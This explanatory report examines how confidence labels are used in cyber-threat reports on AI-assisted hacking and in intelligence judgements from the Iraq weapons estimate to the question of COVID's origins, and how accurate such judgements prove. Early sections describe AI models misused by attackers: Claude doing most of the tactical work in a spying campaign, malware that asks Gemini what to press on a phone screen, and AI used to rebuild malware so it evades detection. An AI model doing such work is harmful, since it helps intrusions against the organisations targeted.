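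Unlike most of these issuers, Google published its reasons. The script was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus and a neat block of code for coloured text. It also contained a severity score that Google believes an AI model made up for the flaw. Language models often invent such details, but people rarely bother to make up an official-looking score for an unpublished flaw.

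These clues are evidence about who wrote the script, but much weaker evidence about who found the flaw, since a skilled hacker could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's evidence about who found the flaw was the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Google argues that language models are good at noticing such contradictions, whereas traditional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but a person reading the code could have found it too.

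Some invented figures help here. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a model wrote the script and thinks that, if it did, there is a 60% chance that it also helped to find the flaw. The chance of both is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. "Likely" would then be the right term for Google's claim as a whole, and "almost certain" for the half of it that concerns the script. The analyst could separate the two:

> An AI model almost certainly wrote this script. We have high confidence in this judgement because the script contains an invented severity score and several other features typical of AI-written code. A model likely also helped find the flaw. We have low confidence in that judgement because it rests only on the type of flaw. The group's exchanges with the model would probably settle the question.

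Google also wrote that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, its own model. This may be the best-supported judgement in the passage, since Google can search its own records for such use, yet it has no confidence label. Google also uses no label where the evidence is clearest. It reports as fact that PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, contains code that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model to get instructions on what to press next.

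### Anthropic and the Chinese spying campaign

Anthropic published two accounts of the campaign on 13 November 2025. In the full report, it states outright that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the web summary, it makes the same claim but prefaces it with "we assess with high confidence". It gives no evidence for the attribution in either. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the company had not offered even an "attribution hint".

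Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He pointed to overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and to targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more he could not disclose.

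These clues support different parts of the claim. Working hours and holidays suggest where the operators were, but Taiwan and Singapore keep the same office hours as Beijing, and a careful impostor could copy them. Even if the operators were in China, they could have been ordinary criminals. The targets and the shared infrastructure connect them to the state. The infrastructure is probably the stronger clue, because many governments would like to spy on technology companies and foreign ministries. Anthropic has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether "high" confidence is justified.

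Critics focused on a different gap. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they used, which investigators usually list when they report a cyber intrusion. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without these indicators other organisations cannot check whether the same group attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and thought existing defences already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the public. That is a reasonable way to protect likely victims, but it doesn't help anyone else judge the label.

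Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted this account. She argued that a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would build its own system and avoid a US company well equipped to catch it, and she suggested that the hackers had wanted Washington to notice. Google's May 2026 report weakens her objection. It describes groups linked to China that used Gemini or tried to pool Claude, Gemini and OpenAI accounts to get cheap, anonymous access, so some such hackers evidently think US models are worth the risk.

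Anthropic applied its high-confidence label only to the identity of the attackers. It gave no confidence level for its more striking claim, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but wrote that the speed and pattern of requests "confirms" it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, objected that outsiders could not see which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework that gave the model its tasks, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic does not explain whether its estimate of human effort, 10 to 20% of the total, includes that work. If it does not, the figure describes only the attacks once they were running and is too low for the operation as a whole.

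Anthropic also wrote that the case "likely" reflects how attackers use other leading models, while admitting in the same sentence that it can see only how people use Claude. "Likely" is an estimative term, and the evidence for it here is thin enough to warrant a low-confidence label.

The attribution later became vaguer. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" and doesn't mention high confidence. This may be loose wording, since the company uses "suspected" for most of the state groups in that report, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic has changed its mind. The company handled a factual error more carefully. A day after publishing the summary, it corrected the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note.

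The September report has more evidence and fewer confidence labels. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator, a nickname, targets in Ukraine and the methods of a group that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. It then writes that its attribution is "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Evidence can be consistent with several suspects, so the phrase doesn't indicate how likely the attribution is. Still, readers have more to go on than in 2025, when they had only a label.

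### Warnings from governments

Six cyber security officials signed the Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, including the director of the US National Security Agency's cyber security directorate and the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre uses the probability yardstick in its own forecasts, but the statement's central forecast uses none of the yardstick's terms. The officials write that frontier AI models are "anticipated" to exceed current industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

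They do not explain whose expectations they mean or how anyone would recognise the transformation. "Months" could mean three or twenty. Later they use the same contrast for a much more modest claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. That claim is easy to accept, given the record of forecasts about AI tests. The first claim might also be right, but nobody could name a date by which it would have been proved wrong.

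The statement is a call to action, and the missing confidence labels do little harm for most of its advice. The agencies urge companies to install security fixes faster, limit access to important systems and rehearse their response to a breach, and they admit that none of this is new. These measures would be worthwhile across a wide range of threat probabilities. But a hospital deciding whether to replace costly old equipment this year or in three years needs to know whether the agencies have secret evidence or have read the same test results as everyone else.

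The US *Annual Threat Assessment* is a formal intelligence product, and the intelligence agencies use estimative terms throughout most of it. For example, they write that China "probably" will keep trying to set the conditions for unification with Taiwan short of conflict in 2026, and that hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. The document contains no confidence labels, and its section on AI has no estimative terms either. There, the agencies write that AI's impact "will" increase and that AI "has the potential" to aid weapons design and influence cyber operations. The first claim is close to certain and the second was already true, so neither would help an official choose between policies. The closest thing to a graded judgement about AI is in a passage on China elsewhere in the assessment, where the agencies write that Beijing will "likely" continue trying to reduce its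 dependence on the United States in areas such as semiconductors and AI.

Earlier editions were sometimes more definite. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the 2024 edition, in which the agencies judged that governments were "likely" to use generative AI and other intrusive technologies to repress people abroad over the next several years. The 2026 edition gave AI much more prominence, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of its role in disinformation or election interference. The omission could mean that the agencies now think the threat is small, that other subjects seemed more urgent or that the administration did not want to raise it. Likelihood and confidence labels cannot help readers tell which, because they apply only to judgements that the agencies include.

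Judging by Computer Weekly's account, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* conveys uncertainty mostly by describing the evidence. Its experts call all four of their paths to 2030 plausible, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. Neither the US nor the UK table gives a probability range for "plausible", and because the paths cover nearly every outcome, little could prove the experts wrong. But they also acknowledge that there is little systematic data on most of the harms, which explains why an estimate would be weak better than "low confidence" alone would.

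### Which judgements get a label

The five documents contain two confidence labels, both "high" and both on attributions. None of the forecasts has one. Five documents are a small sample, but the difference has an obvious explanation. An attribution concerns something that has already happened, and the investigators hold the attack code or the account records, while a forecast about AI has no such evidence. Cyber security companies have also attached confidence levels to attributions for years, partly because accusing a government can have serious consequences. Forecasts about AI are likely to change more as new models appear, so readers have more use for a label on them. US agencies did label their confidence in forecasts in their 2021 climate estimate.

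Both labels may be "high" because companies choose which cases to publish and have little reason to accuse a foreign state on evidence they consider weak. If a company publishes only the attributions it is sure of, labeling them "high confidence" adds almost no information. The label would be more informative if the company also published some attributions with low confidence.

Issuers have good reasons to withhold evidence. A company that explains exactly how it recognised a hacker shows other hackers what to avoid, and the US agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting. But an issuer can describe the kind of evidence it has without revealing the details, as Klein did in a few sentences to a reporter. Anthropic could have put those sentences in its report.

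Even if the evidence were published, a reader could not compare the confidence labels of different issuers. Google does not define "high confidence" in its report, nor does Anthropic in either of its November 2025 accounts. Both companies also use terms such as "suspected" that appear in neither government's table, and Google often writes that a group has a "nexus" with China or Russia without specifying whether the state directs, pays or merely tolerates the group.

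Stating confidence matters because claims pass between companies and governments. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, described an extortion operation in August 2025 that used "an AI tool" against government, health and emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One calls the operation "China-run". The date and targets closely resemble those of an extortion case that Anthropic made public in the same month as the operation and blamed on a criminal. If the two are the same, the link to China came from somewhere other than Anthropic's account, and the Defense One article gives neither a source nor a confidence level for that claim.

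## Do judgements made with more certainty prove right more often?

A record of how often past judgements proved right would still be very useful to readers who cannot compare one issuer's "high confidence" with another's. US analysts tried to compile one in the 1950s. According to *How Good Batting Average* (2016), an article in the CIA's journal, Sherman Kent and his deputy Abbot Smith led a review of the judgements in more than 200 estimates between 1955 and 1962. Smith recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he had once tried to count the right and wrong judgements and work out a score, which "proved to be impossible". Vague wording is one obstacle, since nobody can mark a statement that something "might" happen as wrong. Later researchers set such statements aside, turned the rest into probabilities and compared them with what happened.

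### Finished intelligence

The best record comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a probability beside each forecast, such as 1/10 for a war they thought "very unlikely" to start within six months. The finished reports left the numbers out. Two outside experts later determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

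Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final set, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. Someone who always forecast the share of events that happened would have scored 0.240.

The analysts could have claimed more certainty than they did. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by turning 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%. This adjustment, called extremising, is also used when combining expert forecasts. But Mandel and Barnes chose its size after seeing the outcomes, and they advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it.

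The analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that expert coders rated as difficult or as important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and a wrong forecast about a war harms them more than a timid one.

The good scores might partly reflect what the researchers left out. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. When the researchers put the vaguely worded forecasts back in as 50% forecasts, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated the wording of 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good accuracy and underconfidence. Key judgements were as accurate as the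 other forecasts.

US analysts did much worse when they first had to judge which countries wanted nuclear weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) scored 199 judgements that US agencies made on this question between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% were correct, but accuracy rose suddenly in the early years. According to the article's online appendix, it was 39% in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. The table gives the share of judgements that proved true at three levels of probability.

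| Probability | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 (35%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| 95% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 100% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |

In the 1950s, the agencies' certainty was almost no help in predicting whether a judgement was right, but by the 1960s it was a good guide. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms, and the agencies wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each.

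Miller argues that the agencies learned from these failures, and tests other explanations in the appendix. New staff do not explain the jump between 1958 and 1960, because eight of the 13 people on the supervising board in 1957 were still there in both years. New spy satellites do not explain it either, since they mostly photographed other countries. The numbers are small, though, and one mistaken belief about how fast nuclear weapons would spread could have made many of the early judgements wrong.

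More recent US reports were less accurate than a prediction market. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US analysts had published between October 2012 and May 2014. The forecasts were in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The researchers put the same questions to a market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff use points to buy and sell shares in possible answers and the price serves as a probability. The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from the outcome (0% or 100%), and those inferred from the reports were 42 points away. The five analysts read the reports as giving 24 events a probability of around 70%, but only eight of those events happened.

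But the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates differed by 50 points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and argued that the study had mostly measured the readers' own forecasting ability. The personal forecasts that readers gave before opening a report had a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. The probabilities they attributed to the reports scored worse, at 0.252. Across the five readers, those who were poorer forecasters also attributed poorer forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98.

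Mandel's objection is strong, so the accuracy of the reports remains unknown. He suggests a cleaner trial in which analysts answer set questions using the terms in ICD 203 and the market answers the same questions. The reports may still have been useful, since the five readers improved their own Brier score from 0.194 to 0.150 after reading them, even though the odds they had drawn from the reports were less accurate than their own.

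### Quick answers from nearly 2,000 officials

Friedman, who wrote the earlier papers on confidence with Zeckhauser, collected far more judgements by surveying officials directly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, taken between 2015 and 2023 at four military colleges. More than 90% of most classes took part. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

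Statements that the officials put at 80% were true 55% of the time, those at 90% were true 58% of the time (57% in another passage of the article), and those at 95% were true 62% of the time. More certain answers therefore proved right more often, but accuracy rose by only seven points when certainty rose by 15. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, did much better, and events that they put at 95% happened about 85% of the time.

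The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% to every question. Of the participants, 68% did worse than 0.250. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain. The participants who expressed the most certainty tended to be the least accurate.

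Officials who answered in words instead of numbers were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while statements with a "remote chance" were true only 12% of the time. The difference suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim might be true than how it might be false. Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite questions. Some participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. An analyst who is asked only whether a group has an AI weapon may lean towards yes for the same reason.

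Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen participants spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of those groups' results. They scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 scored by the 643 participants who had not read it. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained group still did worse than a person who answered 50% every time.

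These were survey answers, not finished intelligence. The participants worked alone and quickly, often on subjects outside their jobs, and were told not to look anything up. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, which he argues still matters because first impressions shape later analysis and senior officials often decide without reading a careful assessment. The results are a good reason to distrust officials' hunches, but they are weak evidence of how often reviewed reports are wrong.

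### How both results can be right

The Canadian analysts had time, sources and managers who checked their work, and they knew they would have to defend what they wrote. They could also write "might" when they had no firm view, and forecasts worded that way were not scored. Friedman's participants had to put a probability on every statement, including those they knew nothing about.

The Canadian questions may also have been easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 59% of the forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, with Brier scores of 0 or 0.01. Mandel and Barnes argued against this explanation because people are usually overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, but their analysts were more underconfident about the harder forecasts. Tetlock and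 Mellers reply that the experts rated the difficulty after the events, when an outcome can look more obvious than it was, and that "harder" meant only harder than the others in the set.

The clearest evidence that analysts can be both underconfident and overconfident comes from *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, in which Kelly and Mandel (2024) asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. The analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions, such as whether New York is larger than Tokyo. They were overconfident when asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, because their ranges were too narrow. Since the same analysts made both errors on the same subject in one sitting, neither overconfidence nor underconfidence is true of analysts in general.

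The 70 analysts then took a three-to-four-hour commercial course on judging their own certainty. Afterwards they were less confident on both tasks, which improved their ranges but made them more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence without teaching them to recognise when they were likely to be right. Friedman's two-minute lesson probably works the same way. It helped officials who claimed too much certainty, but it could make the judgements of a unit like the one Mandel and Barnes studied worse. An agency therefore needs to score its own judgements before choosing a remedy.

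### Distant dates and precise claims

Nearly all the Canadian forecasts covered the following year, and within that period accuracy did not depend on whether the deadline was more or less than six months away. Forecasting further ahead is harder. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found much weaker performance, and Tetlock and Mellers write that it was weakest for long-term forecasts, which often covered more than five years.

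*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked old forecasts against what happened and compared nine features that might explain their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, beat qualitative ones. Expert forecasts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. An expert's certainty that a technology will arrive may therefore deserve more trust than the date the expert gives.

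Precise claims are also more likely to be wrong. The US nuclear estimates covered ten years unless they said otherwise. In an appendix, Miller finds that judgements with a more specific period were about 34 percentage points less likely to prove right, after allowing for the date of the estimate and the circumstances of the country. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country will test a weapon within ten years and thinks every year equally likely. The chance of a test within the next two years is then only 16%. A forecast for the shorter period is more useful to a minister, but the analyst must give it a lower probability.

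Analysts can therefore look more accurate than they are by avoiding precise claims. Miller excluded 54 judgements (21%) because they were too vague to score. Private companies face some pressure to be specific. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a review of technology forecasts in MIT's *Technology Review*, notes that every choice of a technology implies a forecast and that investors punish companies for bad choices. Government agencies that warn of distant threats rarely face similar pressure.

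### Testing the labels themselves

All these studies scored probabilities. None compared the accuracy of high-, moderate- and low-confidence judgements, so they do not show whether high-confidence judgements prove right more often than low-confidence ones. Stastny and Lehner came close to having the data for this comparison. Their made-up example of the secret reports begins "We assess with moderate confidence", and they treated that phrase as part of the forecast. But they asked their readers only for a probability and did not record the confidence label.

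Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored the analytical rigour of 105 assessments, which is closer to what a confidence label is supposed to measure. Trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces had written the assessments about real security issues, using public sources. Two raters practised on a shared set, then divided the remaining assessments between them. They marked each assessment from 0 to 3 on seven standards adapted from ICD 203, such as how well it described its sources, explained its uncertainties and considered alternatives. The average total was 8.2 out of 21.

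The more rigorous assessments were more accurate, but the link was modest. The correlation between the total mark and the Brier score was −0.36 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). Correct predictions had clearly higher marks than failed ones once the researchers excluded forecasts of an even chance. Still, roughly a quarter of the correct predictions came from assessments with poor marks.

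The standards that matter most for a confidence label had the weakest links with accuracy. None of the trainees' marks for describing the quality of their sources, separating assumptions from information, or considering alternatives was significantly linked with it. This is a warning for US agencies, which base their labels mainly on sources. It doesn't prove that sources don't matter, because the raters marked how well the trainees described their sources, not how good the sources were. Almost everyone also did badly on describing sources, with an average of 0.65 out of 3, so there was little variation in the marks to compare with accuracy.

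Events the trainees gave an even chance happened only 28% of the time, and those assessments had lower marks than the correct predictions. Some trainees probably wrote "fifty-fifty" because they had not worked out an answer.

Accuracy may be the wrong test of a confidence label. Ruth and Paul, the bank analysts in the earlier example, both put the chance that a claim was genuine at 70%, but Ruth had much less evidence. If both are well calibrated, 70% of the forecasts they make at that level come true, and both have an average Brier score of 0.21. A study comparing their accuracy would find no difference, yet Ruth was right to report low confidence, because a few more claims could move her estimate a long way but would hardly change Paul's. Labels might still predict accuracy if analysts with weak evidence tend to overstate their odds. But if a label describes how stable an estimate is, researchers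 should record estimates, wait for new evidence and check whether the low-confidence ones moved further. Agencies would first need to keep such records, and most do not track even their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

Medical researchers have run a test of this kind. Many organisations that review medical evidence use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence for a treatment's effect, from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for specific faults, such as badly run trials, conflicting results or too few patients. Under an early definition, a "high" rating meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, an idea close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness.

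Gartlehner and colleagues (2016), in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, tested a US version of the system. They prepared 160 documents that presented stronger or weaker evidence about treatment effects for which high-quality evidence already existed. Professional reviewers graded each document without relying on the final answer, and the researchers checked whether its estimate agreed with the one from the high-quality evidence. Estimates with a high grade held up less often than producers and users of such reviews expected, and estimates with a low grade held up more often than expected. The grades scored about 0.57 for separating stable estimates from unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

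GRADE has published criteria, trained reviewers and trials that anyone can count. Intelligence agencies use looser criteria and mostly cannot share their evidence, so without a test they have little reason to assume that their labels predict stability any better than GRADE's do.

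## What became of well-known high- and low-confidence judgements?

Nobody has properly tested the confidence labels, so arguments about them usually rely on a few famous judgements that officials later examined line by line. When one of these judgements goes wrong, the fault may lie in the evidence, in the probability that analysts drew from it, or in the label. A judgement that proves right can also have had the wrong label.

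### Iraq's weapons, 2002

US intelligence agencies ended the key judgements of their October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with a list of confidence levels. The White House released the list in July 2003, and the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry that President Bush ordered, compares the group's findings with the estimate.

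| Label | Judgement | What the searchers found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing, and in part expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | Right only about missiles |
| High | US agencies are not detecting parts of these programmes | Little to detect, apart from missiles |
| High | Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | Banned missiles, but no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
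| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of getting enough weapons-grade material | No test of this, since Iraq never got the material |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | No weapon, and no attempt to revive the programme after 1991 |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States secretly or arm al-Qaida | No stockpiles to use or share |

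Several entries put one label on more than one claim. The moderate-confidence entry joins a correct statement about 2002, that Iraq did not have nuclear weapons, to a forecast that was badly wrong. In a statement that ProCon quotes, Stuart Cohen, a senior official of the National Intelligence Council, later defended the estimate by citing the moderate confidence in the correct claim. The nuclear programme also appears under two labels. The drafters had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one, but the commission describes the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme as one of moderate confidence. The low-confidence entries are questions that the analysts felt unable to answer, not judgements.

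The drafters admitted in the same document that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. They had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, yet estimated it at between 100 and 500 tonnes. They did not explain how they could have high confidence with so little information, and the confidence levels had no definition that would have required them to.

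The evidence was weaker than the analysts admitted. Almost everything they knew about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted a batch of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that almost nothing could have disproved the analysts' theory. The high-confidence entry about undetected programmes has the same weakness, because a search that found nothing would seem to confirm it.

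The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons before and had hidden a large nuclear programme until 1991, and only a handful of his advisers knew that he had stopped. But the commission complained that this reasonable suspicion "hardened into a presumption", and said the agencies should have been more candid about what they did not know. If the drafters had written that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, with low confidence because the judgement rested mostly on its past behaviour, they would still have been wrong, but Congress would have known that it was voting on an inference. The evidence and the probability were also at fault, but the confidence label was the easiest of the three to get right at the time.

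The State Department's intelligence bureau did better on the nuclear question. It argued that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb because it saw no persuasive evidence of a revived programme. The Department of Energy also rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The single label for the view of "most agencies" did not show that the government's main centrifuge experts rejected the most important evidence.

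A week before Congress was to vote on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) later compared with the original and found strikingly different. The public version left out the list of confidence levels and many qualifying phrases such as "we judge". The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reporting behind them, according to Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

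### Iran's nuclear programme, 2007

The drafters of the 2007 estimate on Iran defined their labels and gave separate claims separate ones:

- **High confidence:** Iranian military bodies were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons until autumn 2003, when Tehran halted the work.
- **High confidence:** Iran would not be technically able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015.
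- **Moderate confidence:** Tehran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.
- **Moderate confidence, according to the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council:** the halt covered the entire weapons programme. These two bodies cited gaps in the intelligence.

These judgements have held up fairly well. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Some of the work continued after that, but the inspectors found no credible signs of any after 2009. Iran had also not finished the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. The later work is a reason to qualify the claim that everything stopped in 2003, so the lower label that the Department of Energy and the council gave that claim was appropriate.

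The estimate still gave no probabilities for most of these claims, the fault that Friedman and Zeckhauser criticised. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton points out that "will not be technically capable" reads like a certainty about the future, while "we judge" marks it as an opinion, so a reader cannot tell which the drafters meant. Wheaton also cites a student's thesis in which US estimates worded as certainties were right only about half the time, compared with 75% for those worded as probabilities.

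A greater problem was the phrase "nuclear weapons program". A footnote limited it to weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded the enrichment Iran carried out openly. Making the nuclear material is the hardest part of building a bomb, and Iran was still learning to do it. Readers who missed the footnote could easily conclude that the danger had passed. George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that, after the estimate, he could not have explained an attack on the nuclear facilities of a country his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. The agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme was inactive in 2007, but in the public debate people treated this as fact.

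### Russian interference in the 2016 election

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. All three had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and harm Hillary Clinton, and that he preferred Donald Trump. They also judged that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Clinton. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this, and the NSA had moderate confidence. None of the agencies gave a probability.

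Because the agencies could not publish their best evidence, outsiders could see that they disagreed about the confidence label but not why. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), which contains the declassified assessment, refers to multiple corroborating sources on Russian efforts and attributes some judgements about the Kremlin's intentions to the behaviour of loyal politicians and state media.

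The reasons came out eight years later, when John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered a review. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the first draft put a single high-confidence label on all three of Russia's supposed goals. Everyone at the drafting meeting accepted that label for the goals of undermining democracy and harming Clinton, but the NSA and some others objected to it for the goal of helping Trump, because the sources were few and uncorroborated and the evidence could be read another way. The drafters therefore made that goal a separate judgement, which had not been done in the Iraq list.

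The CIA reviewers sided with the NSA. The assessment's definition of high confidence called for multiple sources, but the drafters had emphasised a single secret CIA report. The rest of the case came from public behaviour and the logic that, in a two-person race, harming one candidate helps the other. One senior officer said of an ambiguous clause in the secret report that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and decided that the drafters had chosen the best reading, but found that they had left out credible reports suggesting that Putin cared less about who won. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment.

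The case against "high" confidence depends partly on which definition applies. ODNI's background paper, published with the assessment, bases confidence on evidence, "logic and reasoning, and precedents". An analyst using that definition could give real weight to the argument about a two-person race. The 2017 publication therefore had two standards for the same label, and the judgement clearly failed only one of them.

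Ratcliffe said the review proved that intelligence leaders had manipulated the assessment. Lawfare replied that the reviewers had criticised a process and lowered a confidence level without disputing the conclusion. The reviewers called the overall assessment "defensible" and praised much of its sourcing, and the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* quotes that passage to defend the assessment. A harsher report by Republican staff on the same committee, which the administration released in July 2025, found that the judgement rested on "one opinion about a text fragment with uncertain meaning", according to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*.

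These two critical reviews are not fully independent. Both came from Trump's political side, and emptywheel's *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Reveal Putin “Was Counting on” a Trump Win* notes that both call the label too high, probably in part because the CIA reviewers used only material the agency had already given to congressional investigators. Stronger support for their view of the label comes from NSA analysts, who raised the same objections in December 2016, before anyone knew how the dispute would develop.

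The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier defended the split. Its *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) called the disagreement "reasonable, transparent, and openly debated", and its full review, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, found the differing levels "justified and properly represented". The senators mainly established that each agency had reached its label openly and without political pressure. The CIA could have done so and still graded its evidence too generously, so these findings do not settle whether it should have written "high".

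Later information has tended to support the judgement itself. The Senate committee reported in 2018 that material obtained after publication gave it further support. That July, when a reporter in Helsinki asked Putin whether he had wanted Trump to win, he said yes, although this does not show that he worked for that result. So the claim may well be right, even though the evidence the agencies had when they published it did not justify their high-confidence label.

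### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies' disagreement about COVID-19 was deeper, because they favoured opposite answers. According to the summary ODNI published in August 2021, the agencies that leaned towards an animal origin gave weight to signs that Chinese officials had not known about the virus beforehand, and to the many ways people have contact with animals. The one agency that leaned towards a laboratory accident pointed to the risks of coronavirus research. Analysts at three others could not agree on either explanation.

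| When | Who | Origin favoured | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal | Low |
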